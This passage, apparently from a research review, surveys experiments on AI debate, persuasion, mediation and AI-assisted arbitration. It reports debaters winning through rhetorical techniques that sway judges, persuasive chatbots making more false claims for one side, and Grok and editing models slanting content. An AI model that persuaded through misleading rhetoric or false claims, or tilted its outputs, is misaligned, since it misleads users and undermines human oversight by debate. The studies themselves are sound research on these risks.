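Judges with mainstream beliefs and sceptics reached about the same accuracy after debate, 71.1% and 69.0%. Compared with consultancy, debate raised final accuracy by 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for sceptics, though the gain for sceptics was not statistically significant. Debate seemed to help mainstream judges more, but this is less certain because a direct test of whether the two groups differed was inconclusive (p = 0.13).

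Judges' confidence was also a little more reliable after debate than after consultancy. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and what turned out to be true, so lower is better. The score was 0.231 for debate and 0.335 for consultancy. Always answering "50%" would score 0.25, so judges' stated probabilities were slightly more accurate than that after debate and less accurate after consultancy.

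That experiment is harder to generalise from because, in all ten technical topics, the true general belief is that scientists have achieved something and the false one is that they have not. The truthful debater can name an aircraft or a telescope, while its opponent has to deny that the achievement happened. Readers who simply favour whoever names something specific would therefore side with the truthful debater, and debate would appear to have led them to the truth.

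After the debate, Carro's team also asked 89 people about a different statement on the same topic. For example, someone who read about the American ban might then be asked whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 50.6% on the first statement and 58.4% on the second. People may have corrected their general understanding of the subject, but the rise was not statistically significant and the second question may have been easier.

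### Panels of people and panels of models

Combining several judges' answers slightly improved human accuracy. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* afterwards sorted 216 participants from three of its experiments into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate. Some participants had gone on to discuss the debate, but the paper counted only the answers they gave before any discussion. Majority votes were right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more confident judges more weight raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, the latter being the highest final accuracy of any arrangement with human judges.

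Most of that gain came from the debate, not the vote. About 59% of the people in the three experiments that supplied these groups were right after reading a debate. If three judges are each right with probability p and make their mistakes independently, a majority of them is right with probability

3p² − 2p³,

which is 63% when p is 0.59. Simple voting did almost exactly that well. Weighted voting did better by two groups out of 72, which is too few to recommend it over a simple majority.

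Confidence was more useful for deciding which verdicts to trust. After debate, 61.3% of individual judgments in a pooled sample were right, compared with 75.0% of those made with at least 85 out of 100 confidence. Only about a quarter of judgments were that confident, so an arbiter using this threshold would have to send most cases elsewhere.

Discussing the debate afterward did not clearly improve accuracy. In groups that talked for three to ten minutes, 63.0% of people were right before the conversation and 62.2% after it. In another version, each person discussed the debate with two models that defended opposite statements. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, too small a change to count as evidence of a benefit. A panel of people who have already read a good debate could therefore vote straight away and lose little accuracy.

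AI judges gave mixed results on the same debates. With no instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance, and the small open-weight model Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The stronger models probably knew many of the facts already, so they had little to learn from the debates and could be confused by them. This would also explain why AI judges gained more in the earlier experiments with hidden texts, where they could not have known the answer.

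The team then instructed AI judges to start from a right or a wrong general belief. Debate hardly changed Claude Sonnet 4's overall accuracy, but it reinforced the assigned beliefs. Accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% among judges given the right belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% among those given the wrong one. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better, with accuracy among judges given the wrong belief rising from 3.5% to 20.2%. However, the instructions told judges both to answer from the assigned belief and to revise it if the arguments were strong enough, so some judges may have answered from the belief instead of weighing the debate.

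Discussion did more harm among identical models than among people. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority were more likely to give up a right answer (16.5% of the time) than a wrong one (8.6%). The reverse was true in panels that mixed different models and personas, where minority judges gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time.

Rahman and colleagues found a more favourable result for AI judges. When GPT-4o played each human participant, with the same background and beliefs about COVID-19, it was right 78.5% of the time after debates in which the debaters knew its persona, compared with 69.8% without a persona. The two teams gave models beliefs in similar ways but got different results, so it is too early to assume that a model assigned a point of view can replace a person who holds it.

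### Rhetoric that shifts a verdict

The debaters in these experiments mostly argued from evidence. A debater could also try to win by exploiting the ways people misjudge arguments. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues tested this in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), using detective stories with known solutions. One model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Both models had the whole story, while the human judges saw only the debate.

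For each altered dialogue, Liu and colleagues rewrote only one side's speeches to use one of four techniques: logical fallacies, jargon, extra length, or anchoring, which exploits people's tendency to lean too heavily on what they read first. They gave the technique to the culprit's accuser in some dialogues and to the innocent suspect's accuser in others. With four stories and two versions of each combination of story, technique and side, there were 64 altered dialogues and four unaltered ones.

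Each of 369 people judged one dialogue. To find the average effect, Liu and colleagues compared how often side A won when it used a technique with how often it won when side B did, and took half the difference:

shift = ½ × [P(A wins, A uses it) − P(A wins, B uses it)].

The shift was 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. A side with an even chance of winning would therefore win about 58.6% of the time if only that side used one of the techniques.

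No single technique had a statistically significant effect. The estimates ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, and each used only part of the sample, so the experiment does not show which technique works best. Length is also hard to classify as mere rhetoric here, because the longer speeches included an extra supporting reason, which may be what some readers responded to.

The dialogues were also atypical, because Liu and colleagues had screened each one with six AI judges. They kept a dialogue only if at least one judge changed its verdict towards the altered side and none changed the other way. Otherwise, they generated a new version. An average speech full of jargon would probably have less effect on people. But training a debater to win involves similar selection, since it rewards speeches that change verdicts, so the result may be a reasonable guide to what a trained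 debater could do.

Only 30% of participants could name the side with the altered speeches, and 11% could name the technique. Those who identified the side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing a technique may protect people from it, but the questions about bias came after the verdict, and people who had already rejected a side may have been readier to call it manipulative.

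Judges were also right more often when the truthful side spoke first (63%) than when it spoke second (41%), whereas AI judges in Carro and colleagues' earlier debates seemed to favor the second speaker. But the speaking order was fixed for each story, with the culprit's accuser opening in two stories and the innocent suspect's accuser in the other two. The first two stories may have been easier to solve, and swapping the order within each story would have shown whether order made the difference.

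People who mentioned physical evidence when explaining their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who did not. This difference could also arise because careful judges look for physical evidence anyway, or because some stories contained more of it. A rule-setter could ask judges to list the evidence for each side before they decide, but nobody has tested whether this would help in these debates.

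### Why debate can help and still reward rhetoric

These findings are compatible because evidence and presentation can both affect a verdict. An opponent is good at supplying what the other side left out. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, 52% of judges' errors in consultancies between people arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence, which an opponent could have quoted. But an opponent cannot stop a judge from being impressed by technical language, and may not get a chance to answer it.

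The sizes of the two effects can be compared in a rough calculation. Suppose a judge is right 70% of the time when both sides argue plainly, as in the COVID-19 debates, and that rhetoric is as powerful as in the detective debates. The statistical model that Liu and colleagues used works in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of one verdict divided by the chance of the other. On that scale,

advantage of the right answer: ln(0.70 / 0.30) = 0.85

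advantage from rhetoric: ln(0.586 / 0.414) = 0.35.

The results below come from adding the second number when the right side uses the technique, subtracting it when the wrong side does, and converting back to percentages.

| Who uses the technique | Right verdicts |
|---|---|
| Neither side, or both equally well | 70% |
| Only the side with the right answer | 77% |
| Only the side with the wrong answer | 62% |

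These figures are only an illustration, because the experiments used different tasks. If each side uses the technique equally often, judges are still right about 70% of the time, so overall accuracy alone would not reveal the problem. But a debater with the wrong answer can raise its chance of winning from 30% to 38% by using the technique, so training on these verdicts would encourage its use. The honest debater has the same incentive. If both learn the technique equally well, the effects cancel, and judges are as accurate as before but read worse speeches.

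In this example, rhetoric would have to be about two and a half times as strong to cancel the advantage of being right. The margin is smaller on harder questions. If judges of a plain debate are right only 58% of the time, a single technique used by the wrong side would lower their accuracy to about 50%. On questions of values, neither side has the advantage of a right answer, so presentation could decide most close cases.

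An arbiter also has to be fair in each dispute, not only accurate on average. If a landlord's advocate writes like a legal brief and a tenant's advocate writes plainly, the jargon might sway the arbiter towards the landlord. That would be unfair to the tenant even if jargon helped tenants just as often in other cases. The rule-setter could have one model rewrite both sides' speeches in the same plain style and let each side check that the rewrite preserved its argument. This would remove differences in jargon and length, but the rewriting model could introduce its own slant.

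### Advocates without an opponent

Much political persuasion happens with no opponent present. A person who reads a leaflet or talks to a campaign's chatbot is in the same position as a judge in consultancy, where the earlier results suggest an advocate can do the most harm.

Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, measured how much such messages persuade people. GPT-4 wrote short messages for and against the claims that American elections are rigged, that deportations are a good answer to illegal immigration, and that vaccine mandates are a good response to pandemics. In some versions it adopted the language and beliefs of a Democrat or a Republican, without naming a party. Eight professional political consultants wrote messages on the same positions. The 4,955 American participants were split almost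 evenly between the two parties, and everyone outside the control group read one message on each issue.

GPT-4's messages in the voice of the reader's own party were not significantly more persuasive overall than its messages in the other party's voice or in no party's voice. Participants correctly identified the party it was imitating only 46% of the time, so the imitation may have been too weak to matter. Hackenburg and colleagues also excluded explicit party labels, which a real campaign could use.

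GPT-4's lead over the human experts depended on the side being argued. The table shows the lead in points on a 100-point agreement scale, with negative values where the experts did better.

| Position | Lead with no role | Lead in the voice of the reader's party |
|---|---|---|
| Elections are rigged | 4.1 | 6.7 |
| For deportations | 3.4 | 4.9 |
| Against vaccine mandates | 6.3 | 5.9 |
| Elections are not rigged | 0.9 | −1.6 |
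| Against deportations | −0.1 | −1.1 |
| For vaccine mandates | 1.5 | 1.2 |

GPT-4 beat the experts on the three positions associated with the American right and roughly matched them on the three associated with the left. All eight experts were Democrats and may have written weaker messages for positions they opposed, although those messages were no shorter than the rest. If they did, they had the same difficulty that Carro and colleagues reported in models. The result therefore does not show that GPT-4 argued better for the right than for the left. An experiment that also included Republican consultants could separate the two explanations.

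How AI compares with human persuaders also depends on who the humans are and which medium they use. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that in conversations about British policy, AI moved people's opinions 8.2 points further than randomly chosen members of the public did, and 5.6 points further than people selected through a four-round persuasion tournament. But *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) found no consistent difference in persuasiveness between a conversation with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a professional campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. Typed conversation suits a model because it can produce relevant facts instantly, while human persuaders can't use voice, pictures or music.

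In the best-known test with voters, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had 2,306 Americans talk to a model assigned to argue for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. They ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), participants knew that the model would try to persuade them. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the average effect in the American experiment at 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, about a third of which remained a month later. The chatbots had a larger effect on a candidate's opponents than on existing supporters. In a similar experiment on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, where party loyalty was less likely to shape people's views, the effect was over ten points.

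### Accuracy by assigned side

The chatbots in the election experiments had matching instructions to be respectful, stick to facts and make a compelling case. Most of their claims were accurate, but the models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the pro-Trump model stood out, and the pattern held across different AI models.

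Checking whether a model helps both sides equally, or whether supporters approve of its arguments, could miss this failure. Readers probably wouldn't notice the difference, since Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reported that chatbots were equally persuasive whether their claims were true or false.

Vargiu and Nai suggest that the models may have less information on one side and so run out of accurate evidence sooner for that candidate, which could explain the gap. Their training text may also contain more false claims from that candidate's supporters, which the models then repeat. Or the fact-checking may have been harsher on one side. Having checkers from both parties rate the same claims, without seeing which chatbot made them, would help rule this out. The evidence covers a few candidates in three elections, so it does not show that models are less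 accurate whenever they argue for the right.

The other large persuasion studies do not settle the matter. Hackenburg and colleagues measured how far GPT-4's messages changed opinions but did not report whether the claims in those messages were true. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), the set of British studies with nearly 77,000 participants, did check accuracy, using a model with web search that rated 81% of the chatbots' claims as more accurate than not. However, the published results compare accuracy between methods of persuasion, not between the two sides of an issue.

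The relationship between persuasiveness and accuracy matters for anyone who asks a model for the strongest possible case. Training chatbots to choose more persuasive replies raised their persuasive effect by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Between two versions of one model, persuasiveness rose by 3.5 points while the share of accurate claims fell by 12.5 points. Vargiu and Nai report that the most persuasive combination of methods moved people by an estimated 16 points on average, and 26 points if they had disagreed at first, but also reduced accuracy. If one side of a dispute has fewer well-supported arguments, pushing both advocates to be more persuasive could widen the gap in accuracy between them.

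An opponent could challenge some of the false claims, which nobody did in the election conversations. Challenges work best when the opponent can show the judge a source, as the debaters in the COVID-19 experiment could. The rule-setter could also require a source for every factual claim and remove claims that fail a check before the judge reads either case. This might leave the weaker side with a shorter case. Letting that side add opinions with caveats would be fairer than letting it add invented facts, provided the judge can tell opinions from factual claims.

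## AI as mediator, referee and arbitrator: trials and systems in use

Suppose the tenants and landlords want a settlement more than a winner. A mediator could help them agree on one, or an arbitrator could hear both sides and impose a decision. If they argue in public, a referee could add context to each side's claims. Companies and researchers have tried AI in all three roles. An unfair arbitrator can do more harm than an unfair mediator, because the parties can reject a mediator's proposal but usually not an arbitrator's award.

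### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine drafts statements that people with opposing opinions can all endorse. Its builders named it after Jürgen Habermas, a political theorist who stressed the role of communication in reaching agreement. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe how it works:

1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
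2. A language model drafts a set of candidate statements, for example 32, that combine the opinions in different ways.
3. A second model predicts how much each person would agree with each candidate, based on what that person wrote. The system turns these predictions into one ranking per person.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects the best candidates.
5. The members rank these candidates themselves, and the winner becomes the group's statement.
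6. Each member writes a critique of the statement. The system uses the critiques to draft and select revised versions, which the members rank again. Finally, they choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The process takes about 15 minutes per question. In the builders' tests, the simulated election in steps 3 and 4 contributed more than any other part to people's approval of the statements. Unlike this system, an ordinary chatbot asked to write a compromise has no explicit step for counting each person's view.

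The voting rule can change the result. Here are invented predictions of how much three people would agree with two statements about rent control, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Statement | First tenant | Second tenant | Landlord | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.5 |

A has the higher average and two of the three people prefer it, but B wins if only the least satisfied person's score counts. Experiments with an earlier version of the system used rules ranging from the average to the lowest score. The Habermas Machine uses rankings, partly because scores reward exaggeration. If the landlord wrote as though A were intolerable and B perfect, the landlord's predicted scores might become 0 for A and 1 for B. B's average would then be 0.73 and A's 0.60, so B would win. The landlord's ranking would stay the same, because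 B was already first.

The machine's builders tested it with more than 5,000 people in Britain and published the results in *Science* in 2024. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, a modest lead over the 50% that would mean no preference. The machine also wrote its statements in seconds, rather than the minutes the mediators needed. Groups were less divided afterwards, and the revised statements won more approval than the originals.

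The first statements reflected majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their numbers. After the critiques, the machine gave minority opinions more weight than their share. This might please a landlord outnumbered by tenants but lead the tenants to ask why their opinions counted for less.

Tessler and colleagues also discuss the system's limits. It does not collect opinions or manage a live conversation, so someone else still chooses the question and the participants. Nobody can fully trace how a language model turned a set of opinions into a statement, which conflicts with the democratic expectation that people can understand the process. They propose combining an explicit voting rule with tools that monitor the models. The predictions also have to be fair. If the second model predicts tenants' preferences more accurately than landlords', landlords have less influence on which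 statements reach the group, even under a rule that treats everyone equally.

The paper's evidence on the machine comes from the people who built it, and using it with very large groups is still only a possibility. The procedure selects statements for predicted approval, much as maximum equal approval does, and no step checks whether they are true. A group could therefore endorse a shared mistake about how rent caps affect building.

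### Experiments with live groups

An AI can also take part in the conversation itself. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) put 1,475 Americans into 281 groups of five and asked each group to choose a fictional city to host a sporting event. The researchers scored each city by subtracting its bad points from its good ones. On all the facts, Eldoron scored 6, Myloria 2 and Cragnio 0. But each member received only some of the facts, selected so that Myloria looked best to everyone. The members had to pool what they knew to see that Eldoron was better.

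Some groups had no help, some saw a message encouraging them to share information, and others had a human or AI facilitator. The AI, GPT-4o, posted every 90 seconds and whenever someone addressed it. Neither kind of facilitator knew anything about the cities. Both were there to make sure everyone spoke and to keep a running list of pros and cons. The AI therefore influenced who spoke and how the group saw the evidence, but the members made the decision.

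Groups with the AI shared more information, because their least active members contributed more. But neither the AI nor the human facilitators significantly improved the final decisions. Sharing only some of the missing facts may not be enough to change a decision. If Myloria leads by three points on the facts everyone knows, revealing two of Eldoron's hidden advantages still leaves Myloria ahead. A running list could then mislead the group, because it includes only what members have mentioned.

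In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave an AI control over how a dissenter's opinion reached the group. They divided 96 people into 24 groups, each with three "senior" members and one dissenting "junior" member, for tasks such as choosing whom to promote to team leader. In one condition, the AI posted its own counterarguments to the majority view every eight turns. In another, the junior member could also send the AI private messages, which it paraphrased and posted as its own opinion. The seniors could not tell which posts came from the junior member.

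The AI's own counterarguments made the atmosphere more flexible and raised satisfaction. The private channel increased junior members' participation but made them feel less safe and less satisfied. Lee and colleagues warn that passing on dissent in this way can lead a group to discount it. A junior member whose argument appears as a machine's suggestion gets no credit for it and can't easily defend it without revealing who wrote it. The findings about junior members come from only 24 people, one per group, but they are still a reason for a mediator to ask permission before speaking for someone.

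*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) tested an AI mediator that could propose terms. Each of 164 people played an online seller, and GPT-4o played a buyer who claimed to have received the wrong basketball jersey. They argued about a refund, the negative reviews each had posted about the other, and apologies. Some disputes had the AI mediator, some had an untrained human mediator, and the rest had no mediator.

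A small model read each message and rated the need to intervene from 1 to 10. If the rating was above 7, GPT-5 wrote a message. Both the AI and the human mediators could see how much each side cared about each issue. The AI controlled when to intervene and which deals to suggest, but the parties could reject any deal or leave without one.

| Condition | Disputes | Ended without a deal |
|---|---|---|
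| AI mediator | 55 | 47.3% |
| No mediator | 59 | 54.2% |
| Human mediator | 50 | 58.0% |

These differences could easily be due to chance. The gap between the AI and the human mediators is about 11 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 19 points either way.

The AI was better than human mediators at calming the sellers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the negative emotion in the sellers' messages fell from 0.24 before the AI's interventions to 0.18 after them, while human mediators produced no significant change. However, another model rated the emotions, and its ratings agreed only moderately with human ratings for anger and hardly at all for fear or sadness.

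The AI also suggested trade-offs at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators. A trade-off helps when the sides care about different things. For example, a seller might put 70 of 100 importance points on getting the buyer's review removed and only 10 on avoiding a refund, while the buyer in the experiment put 57 on the refund and 14 on keeping the review up. If the seller gives the refund and the buyer removes the review, the buyer gains 57 points and the seller 70. If the seller refuses the refund and the review stays up, the buyer gains only 14 and the seller 10.

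To measure the room for such deals, Hale and Gratch subtracted the cosine similarity of the two sides' priorities from 1. The invented seller and the buyer score 0.59. But real sellers, on average, also cared most about the refund, and those average priorities give a score of only 0.08. When there was more room for trade-offs, the AI seemed to help the parties gain more in total than human mediators did, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). A dispute that ended without a deal counted as zero points, so the total gain depends on both the quality of deals and the chance of reaching one.

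None of these experiments compared the AI with professional human mediators. Hale and Gratch acknowledge that high-stakes use would require that comparison, as well as tests on disputes in which people play both sides.

### A lean in the referee

A social network can use AI to explain posts to millions of readers, making the AI a mediator they did not request. X, formerly Twitter, has an "Explain this post" button that prompts Grok to add context. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) audited this feature on 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts about abortion. They ran X's published instructions through Grok's API five times per post. Each run produced three claims, 1,170 in total, and GPT-5.4 classified which side each claim supported.

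For pro-choice posts, 35% of Grok's claims supported the post and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, a majority supported the post and 4% opposed it. After adjusting for repeated runs, Tsirtsis and colleagues estimated that Grok's claims were 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one, with a 95% interval from 9 to 38.

They then removed each of X's four guidelines in turn. Only the instruction to provide "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives" made a significant difference to the lean. It added about 20 points to the gap, and the gap that remained without it was not significant. This may be because Grok treats the pro-choice position as mainstream and so looks for claims against it. The audit covered one topic and a small number of posts, and it classified the claims by stance, not accuracy. But the comparison between prompts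 is strong evidence that the wording caused much of the lean.

AI can also bias an argument while editing it. Tsirtsis and colleagues asked nine models to draft or improve posts on 13 contested topics while preserving the writer's meaning. Models from every family they tested pushed the posts in particular directions, such as towards gun control and against atheism. When asked directly, the models expressed positive opinions of atheism, so a test of a model's stated opinions could miss the direction of its edits. Biased editing is a problem for any arbiter that rewrites both sides' speeches in a plain style to remove the effect of rhetoric.

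A small tilt can grow as it spreads. In the network model that Tsirtsis and colleagues developed, each person has an opinion from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). In every round, people partly return to their original opinion and partly move towards the opinions in the posts they read:

new opinion = λ × original opinion + (1 − λ) × average opinion in the posts.

The number λ measures stubbornness. The AI edits each post before anyone reads it and pulls it towards a point ν that it treats as neutral:

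opinion in the post = m × writer's opinion + (1 − m) × ν.

Suppose the average opinion starts at 0.50, with m = 0.9 and ν = 0.8. The first edit moves the average post to 0.53. If λ is 0.3, readers move to 0.521. Their next posts start from 0.521, and the AI raises those too, which brings readers to 0.534. Opinion eventually settles at 0.557, a total shift nearly twice the size of the first edit.

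If everyone is equally stubborn and influence is evenly balanced across the network, the final shift equals the first edit's shift multiplied by

(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)).

| Stubbornness (λ) | Multiplier | Final average opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.7 | 0.642 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 0.557 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.519 |

The tilt in an AI's edits has less effect on stubborn people and is amplified by people who are easily influenced. Tsirtsis and colleagues also simulated a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, using the tilt they measured in a Google model's edits. When 60% of users let the AI edit their posts about abortion, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the initial one.

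These are simulations that assume readers take edited posts at face value and the same AI edits all of them. Readers who recognised AI writing might discount it, and the effects of rival models with different leanings could partly cancel out. The simulations are most relevant to a platform with a single built-in assistant.

### Arbitration with a human signature

The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that administers private dispute resolution, opened its AI Arbitrator to construction cases in November 2025. Mondaq's *Keeping Up With The Machines* (September 2026) reports that the association trained the system on more than 1,500 annotated awards, and describes a product for construction disputes decided on documents alone. The association had planned to add other types of case during the year, but Lerner (2026), in *Arbitration*, reported that the association considered the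 tool unsuitable for disputes with live witnesses or complex facts.

The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) require both sides to agree to the process. The claimant pays $2,500 and files its case, the respondent answers, and the claimant may reply, so the claimant has the last word on its own claim. The AI summarises the submissions for the parties to check, selects a human arbitrator from the association's list, and drafts an award with reasons. The arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft before signing it. The award is normally due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' feedback. Afterwards, the arbitrator can correct only clerical and calculation errors.

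The American Arbitration Association says that a human always decides, although under its rules the parties consent to the AI making a "preliminary decision". Both descriptions can be accurate, but how much the human decides depends on how often arbitrators depart from the AI's draft. Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?* argues that a first draft tends to shape the final text, and criticises the association for giving no firm guidance on how thoroughly the human should review the case. According to the association's *AI Arbitrator* page, the parties see neither the draft nor the AI's analysis of the key issues, so they cannot point out a mistake in either before the award is final.

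The association could measure the draft's influence by giving the same closed case to two groups of arbitrators and showing the AI's draft to only one group. If the group with the draft reached the AI's result much more often, the human review would be a weaker check on the AI than it appears.

An AI arbitrator could learn a bias from its training data, and the reviewer might not notice. In *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator*, published in Mealey's International Arbitration Report, the lawyer Omer Er argues that past awards contain past arbitrators' biases. If those arbitrators were too quick to believe large contractors, for example, the AI could learn to do the same, and a reviewer from the same profession might find the result normal.

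The AAA's AI arbitrator has little track record. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reported that it had not issued any awards by March 2026, and Simson (2026), in *Excitement, Tinged With Skepticism, Over AAA's AI Arbitrator*, found many lawyers reluctant to be the first to use it. The association has since cited early results in which cases finished 20–25% faster. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* reported a larger estimate from the association, that cases could take 30–45 days instead of 60–75, a reduction of 40–50%. Neither figure measures whether the awards are fair.

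Other organisations divide the work between AI and humans differently. In August 2026 the Canadian firm ADR Chambers (2026) launched a service for small claims in which the AI makes the findings and decides the case, and a human then confirms that the reasoning is sound. The International Chamber of Commerce is preparing a framework that leaves decisions to human arbitrators, according to *ICC AI Protocol Seeks To Preserve Arbitrators' Authority* (Bolado, 2026).

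Courts have yet to rule on how much an arbitrator may delegate to AI. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a losing party asked an American court to cancel an award, alleging that the arbitrator had outsourced the decision to AI. The court dismissed the request in December 2025 on jurisdictional grounds.

### Proposals for public referees

The economist Robin Hanson wants AI to judge debates about public policy. In *LLM-judged policy debates*, posted on Overcoming Bias, he argues that conventional wisdom about many policies conflicts with details that experts know, but that people accuse experts of political bias when they point this out. Language models also repeat the conventional wisdom when asked a simple question, although they have learned many of the details that contradict it. A debater could therefore point out those details.

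Hanson proposes a format in which two debaters and an AI judge each begin by publishing a short position on a policy claim, perhaps with a score from 0 to 100. The debaters would then submit analyses of around 2,000 words that cite expert findings, and the judge would respond with its own analysis and an updated position. After three cycles, the judge's latest position would become the verdict. Hanson also suggests training the judge beforehand in a framework that everyone accepts, such as economic efficiency.

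One reader objected that models are too easy to manipulate and that the debates would become a contest of "magic phrases". *Jagged Judges* supports this concern, having found that challenges tailored to a judge's replies changed most of its verdicts on borderline cases. Hanson's judge would face pressure from both sides, which might partly cancel out, but the more skilful debater could still win with the weaker case. Researchers could check whether sound arguments or mere pressure change the judge's position by testing the scheme on claims where the conventional view is known to be right as well as on ones where it is known to be wrong. A good judge would change its position only where the conventional view is wrong.

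Another reader rejected the premise that people are less likely to accuse AI of bias. This reader wrote that all sides already do so, and that the accusation is hard to refute because outsiders can't trace how a model reached its answer. Surveys in which Americans of both parties saw a slant in most models' answers support the first point. Publishing the judge's position after each cycle would help a little, since spectators could at least see which arguments changed it.

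The shared framework could also favour one side, as any judging criterion could. For example, a judge trained to value only economic efficiency would give no independent weight to a tenant's wish to stay in a neighbourhood.

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, gives AI a smaller role. In *AI Referees Can Help*, Tang (2026) argues that public AI referees can shift attention from which side people are on to what is happening. Elsewhere, Tang compares an AI facilitator to "a glorified chess clock" and contrasts it with a ruler that replaces human judgment. At a Taiwanese citizens' meeting on online fakes, AI helped 45 groups of about ten people see where they agreed and produced a report the same day, which usually takes days.

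For platforms with no institution that everyone trusts, Tang points to Community Notes on X. A note appears under a post only if people from opposing sides approve of it, and X has published the algorithm. Tang says AI models such as Grok can now help draft these notes. Grok also explains posts through the "Explain this post" button, but readers see those explanations without any such approval. Requiring approval from opposing sides would probably have stopped some of the slanted claims in the abortion audit, though it could also stop accurate claims that one side disliked.

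In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which told federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. An official could therefore still request a one-sided brief. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to include these principles in their contracts and to update their purchasing policies by March 2026. The order does not apply to the chatbots that companies offer to the public.

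The order lets suppliers meet the disclosure requirement by revealing documents such as a system prompt. X's instructions for Grok were also public, but the explanations were still slanted. Disclosure made it possible to find the cause, but finding it still required an audit. Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that such a slant is probably legal in the European Union because it is unlikely to count as a systemic risk under the AI Act.

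### The case for an AI arbiter

The argument for using AI as a neutral arbiter has four premises: an AI has no stake in the outcome, it treats like cases alike, outsiders can test it, and both sides can accept it. If all four were true and the AI were also competent, the case for using it would be strong.

An AI arbiter has no money or property at stake in a dispute, but the company that runs it may have political or commercial interests and can act on them with a single sentence in a prompt. The audit of Grok shows that one instruction can have a large effect, whatever X intended by it. The arbiter and one of the parties may also be models from the same developer. In the jersey disputes, OpenAI made both the model that played the buyer and the models that mediated. Hale and Gratch found no sign that this helped the buyer, but they did not set out to test for it. A party to a real dispute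 would want to know who built the arbiter, who wrote its instructions and who pays for it.

Consistency is a weaker advantage than it seems. Tsirtsis and colleagues ran every post five times because Grok's answers vary, and changing the order of two arguments can reverse a model's verdict. Even a perfectly consistent AI could apply the same bias to everyone. Suppose 1,000 human mediators each lean towards one side by about 10 points, in directions that are independent and balanced overall. Their average lean across 1,000 disputes would be only about

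10 / √1,000 ≈ 0.3 points.

An AI that leaned 3 points towards landlords every time would be fairer than a typical human in any single dispute, but its average lean across disputes would be ten times larger than the human average. Human mediators can share a bias too, so their errors may cancel out less than in this example. The example is still a reason not to send every dispute in a country to one model.

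The third premise is the strongest. Tsirtsis and colleagues deleted one guideline, reran the same posts and found that the lean shrank. Nobody can remove one influence from a human referee's upbringing and repeat the test. But outsiders can only test what the operator lets them see. X published its instructions, and DeepMind released the questions and data from the Habermas Machine experiments. The American Arbitration Association keeps its cases confidential and, according to Mondaq's article, has not published how its AI selects the human arbitrator. A test also covers only one version of a system, so the operator would have to repeat it after each update.

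The evidence is weakest that both sides will accept an AI's decision. People endorsed the Habermas Machine's statements, but no one lost money or a home because of one. Accepting a text that includes one's own view is much easier than accepting a ruling against oneself, and none of these trials measured whether losing parties thought an AI's decision was fair. The slow start of AI arbitration suggests that lawyers, at least, need more convincing. The association's rules let a respondent refuse the AI process and use ordinary arbitration instead. Bloomberg Government reported that the association expects to extend the tool to consumer and employment disputes. The right to refuse would matter much more in those disputes, because a company usually writes the contract.

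A deeper objection is that no arbiter can be fully neutral, however well it does on these four points. Fisher and colleagues made this argument about political answers, and it applies equally to procedures, because whoever designs the arbiter has to make choices that each help somebody. In the example with statements A and B, a rule that follows the majority favours the tenants, and a rule that protects the least satisfied person favours the landlord. Choosing neither rule leaves the group without a statement.

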